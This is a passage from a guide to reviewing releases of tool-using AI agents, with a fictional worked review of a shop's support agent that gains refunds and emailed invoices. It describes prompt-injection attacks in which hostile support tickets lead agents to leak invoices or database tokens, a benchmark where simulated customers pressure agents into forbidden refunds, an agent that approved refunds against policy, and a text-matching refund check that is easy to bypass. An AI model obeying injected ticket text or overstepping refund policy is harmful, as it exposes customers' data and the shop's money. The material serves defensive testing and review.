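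Approvers can also get tired. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests moving people between tasks and flagging low-quality approvals. If an approver accepts every line within seconds, the company should find out whether the summaries are too long or the approver has stopped reading.

### Testing the gate with seeded changes

The only way to know whether the gate works is to put known changes through it. The company makes a test copy of the agent, has someone outside the review add the changes, and compares the resulting summary with a list of expected results:

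| Seeded change | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A tool that pays suppliers | A new line with "moves money" |
| An optional recipient on an existing email tool | A line with "sends or publishes outside" |
| An extra scope on a key, with no change to code | A line for each effect that the scope allows |
| An approval step switched off in the host | A line, although every tool is the same |
| Two harmless tools that together form a path for data theft | One line for the combined effect |
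| A tool on a server whose code nobody can read | A line under "unknown" |
| A warning added to the gate's ignore list | A question for the owner of the gate |
| Twenty reworded descriptions | No line |

The last row matters because a gate that flags everything would pass all the other tests. For each missing seed, the tester should find the step that lost it, because a tool that never reached the inventory needs a different fix from one the reviewer put in the wrong group.

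The approver needs testing too, because a correct summary doesn't help if the approver doesn't read it. Anthropic's experiment is a good model because it changed only the text of the prompt, so no dangerous command could run. A company can similarly add an invented line to a real summary and reveal it as soon as the approver has decided. The company should tell approvers that these tests happen, but not when. Hossain and colleagues also measured how many harmless requests people approved, since an approver who refuses everything would catch every planted test but stop all useful work.

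A few seeds can't show that the gate is reliable. A gate that misses about 14% of dangerous changes still has a 5% chance of catching all 20 independent seeds. The company should therefore add new seeds with each release, starting with any real dangerous change that the gate missed.

### Substantial modification under EU law

Sometimes the company's own approver can't make the final decision. The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before certain high-risk AI systems go on the market, to check that they meet the law's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that affects either the system's compliance or the purpose for which it was assessed. Such a change requires a new assessment. If another company makes the change and the system remains high-risk, that company takes on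 the provider's duties.

Adding a refund tool to an ordinary support agent would not normally count as a substantial modification, because the agent isn't high-risk, but a change to a hiring agent could. For example, if a provider assessed an agent that ranks job applications for a recruiter, a later release might let the agent reject applicants by itself. The original assessment probably relied on the recruiter making the decision, so the provider's lawyers would have to consider whether the system still meets the requirement for human oversight. The reviewer can mark the line "possible substantial modification" and attach the old assessment to help them. A provider that expects to add such a tool can include it in the first assessment, since the definition covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan.

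According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety rules, such as lifts. A company that sells a hiring agent should start saving its baselines well before December 2027, because it can't show what a release changed without a record of the version it assessed.

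## A worked review of a customer-support agent

This case and its figures are fictional. An online shop has an agent that helps its staff answer about 400 support tickets a day. In version 7, the approved baseline, the agent can read tickets, search orders, fetch invoices, save internal notes and draft replies, which a member of staff reads and sends.

The release note for version 8 promises "refunds, emailed invoices and a better model". The release actually makes eight changes.

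### The two inventories

In shortened form, the reviewer's records look like this:

```
BASELINE: VERSION 7

tickets | read ticket | GET /tickets/{id}
    tool         read_ticket
orders | search orders | GET /orders
    tool         search_orders
    limit        1 to 100; if omitted, 20
orders | get invoice | GET /invoices/{id}
    tool         get_invoice
    email_to     not accepted; server sends no email
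tickets | draft reply | POST /drafts
    tool         draft_reply
    text         up to 4,000 characters
    approval     a member of staff sends each reply
tickets | add note | POST /notes
    tool         add_note
    readers      staff only

payment key      read payments
refund approval  no rule
model            A

NEW: VERSION 8

tickets | read ticket | GET /tickets/{id}
    tool         read_ticket
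orders | search orders | GET /orders
    tool         search_orders
    limit        1 to 100; if omitted, 50
orders | get invoice | GET /invoices/{id}
    tool         get_invoice
    email_to     any string; if omitted, no email
tickets | draft reply | POST /drafts
    tool         draft_reply
    text         up to 2,000 characters
    approval     a member of staff sends each reply
tickets | add note | POST /notes
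    tool         write_note
    readers      staff only
payments | refund payment | POST /refunds
    tool         create_refund
    amount       required; at least €0.01
    destination  the card that made the payment
    per ticket   one refund, enforced by the server

payment key      read payments, create refunds
refund approval  none up to €50; support lead above €50
model            B
```

A program matches the entries by server, operation and endpoint, and lists the differences. The reviewer adds the verdicts:

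| | Type | What changed | Before | After | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Added | Refund payment | None | `create_refund` | New capability, together with 5 and 6 |
| 2 | Changed | Invoice, `email_to` | Not accepted | Any string | New capability; completes a path for data theft |
| 3 | Changed | Note, tool name | `add_note` | `write_note` | Nothing new |
| 4 | Changed | Search, default `limit` | 20 | 50 | Ask, unless someone has marked page size harmless |
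| 5 | Changed | Payment key | Read | Read and refund | Part of 1 |
| 6 | Changed | Refund approval | No rule | None up to €50 | Part of 1 |
| 7 | Changed | Reply, maximum length | 4,000 | 2,000 | Nothing new |
| 8 | Changed | Model | A | B | Test behaviour |

### Refunds without approval

Changes 1, 5 and 6 belong together because none of them alone lets the agent pay anyone. The agent needs the tool to use the wider key, and without that key the payment provider would reject every refund. The approval rule only matters once the agent has both, and it then lets the agent issue refunds of up to €50 without anyone checking them.

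The reviewer should check what else the wider key allows. If the shop used Stripe, the reviewer could look this up in Stripe's *API permissions reference*, which lists the permission each request needs.

The next question is how much money could leave in a day. The server allows one refund per ticket, so on an ordinary day the most the agent could pay out unattended is

400 tickets × €50 = €20,000.

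This limit works only if the host attaches the ticket number to each call. If the model supplied the number, it could get around the limit by entering a different one for a second refund.

Refunds would normally total less than the €20,000 maximum, because most tickets have nothing to do with refunds. But the shop doesn't control how many tickets arrive. Someone who discovered that the agent gave refunds easily could open hundreds more, and with 1,000 tickets the maximum would be €50,000. A cap of €500 a day on unattended refunds applies however many tickets arrive. It allows ten refunds of €50, and any after that wait for the support lead. A fraudster could use up the cap early in the day, and honest customers would then wait longer for their money, but the shop would lose no more than €500 a day without a person's approval.

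Wrong refunds can go unnoticed for some time. Digital Today reports that Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, described a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself. The account is second-hand, but it is a reason to have the server alert someone whenever the agent reaches the cap.

### Invoices to any address

To see what change 2 adds, the reviewer compares the paths for data theft in the two versions. Orders and invoices are private data, and a ticket is outside content that anyone can write. In version 7, the only way out was a reply that a member of staff had to send. Version 8 adds an outward channel with no approval, so the number of unguarded paths goes from

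2 × 1 × 0 = 0

to

2 × 1 × 1 = 2.

A stranger could submit a ticket telling the agent to fetch other customers' invoices and email them to the stranger. Nothing limits how many invoices the agent could send in response to one ticket.

The second path is less obvious because data can leave in the email address itself, as with the link checker. The email contains only an invoice, not the results of an order search, but if the agent sent it to `anna-berg-12-mill-lane@attacker.example`, whoever ran that mail server would learn where Anna Berg lives.

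Researchers have demonstrated this kind of attack on real products. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a scenario from the security company General Analysis in which an attacker files a support ticket containing instructions for a coding agent. When a developer later asks the agent to list the latest tickets, the agent reads a private table of access tokens and copies the contents into the ticket, where the attacker can see them. Willison (2025) describes a similar attack through Atlassian's MCP server, which could also post replies to a ticket.

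*Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* is Supabase's own account of the problem. Its author at first wanted to question the server's setup, but then accepted that many people who program with AI build directly on their live database.

In both attacks the data left through the ticket, without any email. The shop's reviewer should therefore check who can read the agent's notes. If customers could see them, version 7 would already have had an unguarded path for data to leave, and the reviewer would have to report it even though this release didn't create it.

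### The rename, the page size and the shorter reply

The rename in change 3 is harmless. The new tool has the same server, operation, endpoint and code as the old one, and a test note is visible only to staff. The reviewer also searches the host's settings for `add_note` and finds no rule that depends on the old name. The rule from Ameur and colleagues treats every added tool as new authority, so a host that followed it would still ask for approval.

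Change 7 only removes something the agent could do. Such changes are common. Ameur and colleagues counted 333 strict narrowings among the 1,197 changed schemas in their study. The shorter limit might cut off a long answer, but the person who sends the reply would notice.

Change 4 is harder to classify than it looks. The agent could already request up to 100 orders, but SchemaCaps still sends the new default page size to a person for review unless the shop has marked page size as harmless.

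It may be better to leave `limit` unmarked here, because once it is on the list of harmless arguments, the host will also ignore a later change of its maximum from 100 to 10,000. A hostile ticket could then expose far more orders in one search. Leaving it unmarked has little downside, since a changed default played a part in only one of the 412 widenings that Ameur and colleagues found.

### Testing the new model

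The same provider runs both models, so change 8 creates no new disclosure and gets no risk tag. But model B may be easier to talk into a refund. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends treating a change of model as a separate release rather than a routine software update. The shop may have little choice about the timing, because providers often retire a model within 12 to 18 months of its general release.

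*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in a very similar setting. Each model worked for a simulated retailer and had 33 tools and a written policy. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a customer who wanted something the policy explicitly forbade, such as a new gift card sent to an outside address. The customer couldn't see the policy, but changed tactics whenever the agent resisted.

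With the same tools and policy, the failure rate ranged from 28% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 48% for Mistral Large 3. Failures included both forbidden actions and cases where the agent resisted the attack but then failed to provide the help that the policy allowed. Counting the second kind makes sense because an agent that avoids forbidden actions by refusing everyone is useless.

Attacks worked better when the customer began with a genuine, unrelated request, and the average failure rate rose from 39% to 56%. Repeating the whole policy just before the attack made almost no difference for the two models tested this way.

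The shop's reviewer can borrow this design's persistent customers, its attacks that follow a friendly request, and its honest requests that resemble the attacks. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests keeping a fixed set of such tests and running it whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. The new model should still follow the rules that the old one followed, though its wording may differ.

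The reviewer runs 600 ordinary tickets and 200 hostile ones through both models, using a test account at the payment provider. Model B handles 98% of the ordinary tickets correctly, compared with 90% for model A. But model B issues a forbidden refund on 36 of the hostile tickets, compared with 12 for model A.

### The reviewer's summary

The approvers receive this:

```
RELEASE    Support agent, version 8
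BASELINE   Version 7, approved 12 May by the head of support
REVIEWER   L. Okafor, who did not write the change

NEW
1. The agent can refund up to €50 per ticket without anyone
   checking: at most €20,000 on a day with 400 tickets.
   Tag        moves money
   Approval   none up to €50; support lead above
   Undo       only if the customer pays again
   Evidence   changes 1, 5 and 6
   Decides    head of finance

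2. A hostile ticket could make the agent send customers'
   invoices and order details to any email address.
   Tag        sends or publishes outside
   Existing   reads private data, takes in outside content
   Approval   none          Undo   impossible
   Evidence   change 2
   Decides    head of support and privacy officer

QUESTION
3. A search returns 50 orders by default, not 20. The agent
   could already ask for 100.
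   Evidence   change 4
   Decides    head of support

BEHAVIOUR
4. The new model issued forbidden refunds on 36 of 200 hostile
   test tickets. The old model did so on 12.
   Evidence   change 8 and test results
   Decides    head of finance

NO NEW EFFECT   changes 3 and 7
```

### The decisions

The head of finance approves line 1 with a limit of €500 a day for unattended refunds, which the payment server has to enforce. On line 4, she accepts the new model on condition that the cap is in place. If ten hostile tickets arrive in a day and the model fails on 18% of them, as in the tests, the shop would lose at most

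10 × 0.18 × €50 = €90

on average. A determined fraudster might do much better than the test tickets, but the most the shop could lose without a person's approval would still be €500. For larger refunds, the support lead will see more bad requests than before, so the head of finance makes sure he knows about the test results.

She considers asking for a check on each refund instead of a cap. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tried a similar check, using a program that compared each proposed change with rules based on the retailer's policy. It lowered the average failure rate by only about 8 percentage points, to 31%. The program checked the call and the database but not the conversation, so it could miss violations that were evident only from what the customer had written. She can therefore rely on a rule to limit the amount of a refund, but perhaps not to determine whether the customer deserves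 one.

The head of support and the privacy officer approve emailed invoices only if they go to the address on the order. One way to enforce this is to let the model propose an address and have the server reject any that doesn't match. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a similar check for refunds. In one example, a customer asks for a refund to a Mastercard, but the policy allows only the original payment method or an existing gift card. The software blocks the call and returns the reason. The agent then explains the rule and refunds $989.70 to the gift card.

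The other way is to replace `email_to` with a yes-or-no argument, `email_customer`, and have the server look up the address. The approvers choose this because the model then never writes an address. A hostile ticket could still make the agent email customers their own invoices, which would be annoying but wouldn't disclose anything to a stranger. The reviewer confirms that none of the agent's tools can change the address on an order.

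The head of support approves the new search default without marking `limit` as harmless.

### The second comparison

The developers build version 8.1, and the reviewer compares it with version 7, which is still the baseline.

The comparison shows the expected refund cap and new `email_customer` argument. It also shows that `get_invoice` now accepts arguments that its schema doesn't name, a change nobody asked for. When the reviewer sends a test call with `email_to`, the server emails the invoice to the address in the call. The developers had removed `email_to` from the schema but left the code that handled it, and the new schema was missing the line that rejected unknown arguments.

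Version 8.2 fixes both faults. The reviewer then tests each limit with a call that should fail or wait:

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A second refund on the same ticket | The server refuses |
| A refund of €50.01 | The call waits for the support lead |
| An eleventh €50 refund on the same day | The call waits for the support lead |
| Two €50 refunds at the same moment, with €50 left under the cap | One runs and the other waits |
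| An invoice request with `email_to` | The server refuses |

The fourth test matters because a server may check the day's total for both calls before it records either one, and then pay both.

The sample refund agent in Saboo and Dong's (2026) *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* has a limit that is easy to bypass. In their example, an attacker with a damaged $149 order demands $10,000. They put a check between the model and the database rather than relying on the prompt to prevent this, but the check only looks for the text "149.00" in the database command. A command that set the refund to $10,000 and mentioned 149.00 somewhere else would pass. A real system would need to compare the numbers, and a reviewer who read "the gateway enforces the limit" would not learn that this one only matches text.

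Once version 8.2 passes, the approvers sign off on it, and its inventory becomes the baseline for version 9.

### If the reviewer had compared only names

Suppose the reviewer had compared only the lists of tool names. The result would have been short:

added = {`create_refund`, `write_note`}

removed = {`add_note`}.

The list omits six of the eight changes. It doesn't show that invoices can go to strangers, and it includes a rename that needs no decision. It shows the refund tool, but the head of finance might assume that a person approves each refund, as a person does for each reply.

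With a different server, even the refund tool could have been missing from the comparison. On Stripe's MCP server, a refund goes through `stripe_api_write`, which the agent might already have had for something else. Stripe requires a person to confirm the refund. The agent provides a link, and the user has 24 hours to approve the request in Stripe's dashboard. Stripe describes this procedure for agents that connect with a user's own login, so a company whose agent has its own key should test whether it applies there too.

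### If the reviewer had averaged the scores

Suppose instead that the shop rated each change from 0 to 10 and sent a release to an approver only if the average was above 5. A reviewer might give these ratings:

| Change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

The average is 36 / 8 = 4.5, so the release would go out without an approver seeing it, even though it adds unattended refunds and a way to steal invoices. Without the rename and the shorter reply limit, which are both harmless, the average would have been 36 / 6 = 6, and the release would have been stopped.

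Averaging would also have hidden the problem with the new model:

| Test tickets | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|
| 600 ordinary | 540 (90%) | 588 (98%) |
| 200 hostile | 188 (94%) | 164 (82%) |
| All 800 | 728 (91%) | 752 (94%) |

Model B's overall score is three points higher, although it gives in to three times as many hostile tickets. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a small, manual comparison of Claude models on programming tasks. Database and login functions stayed stable across models, but tasks that required structured data often broke, and an overall score would not have shown the difference. With the same model, one function passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The shop should therefore report results on hostile tickets separately and repeat those tests from time to time, even when no one has announced a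 change.
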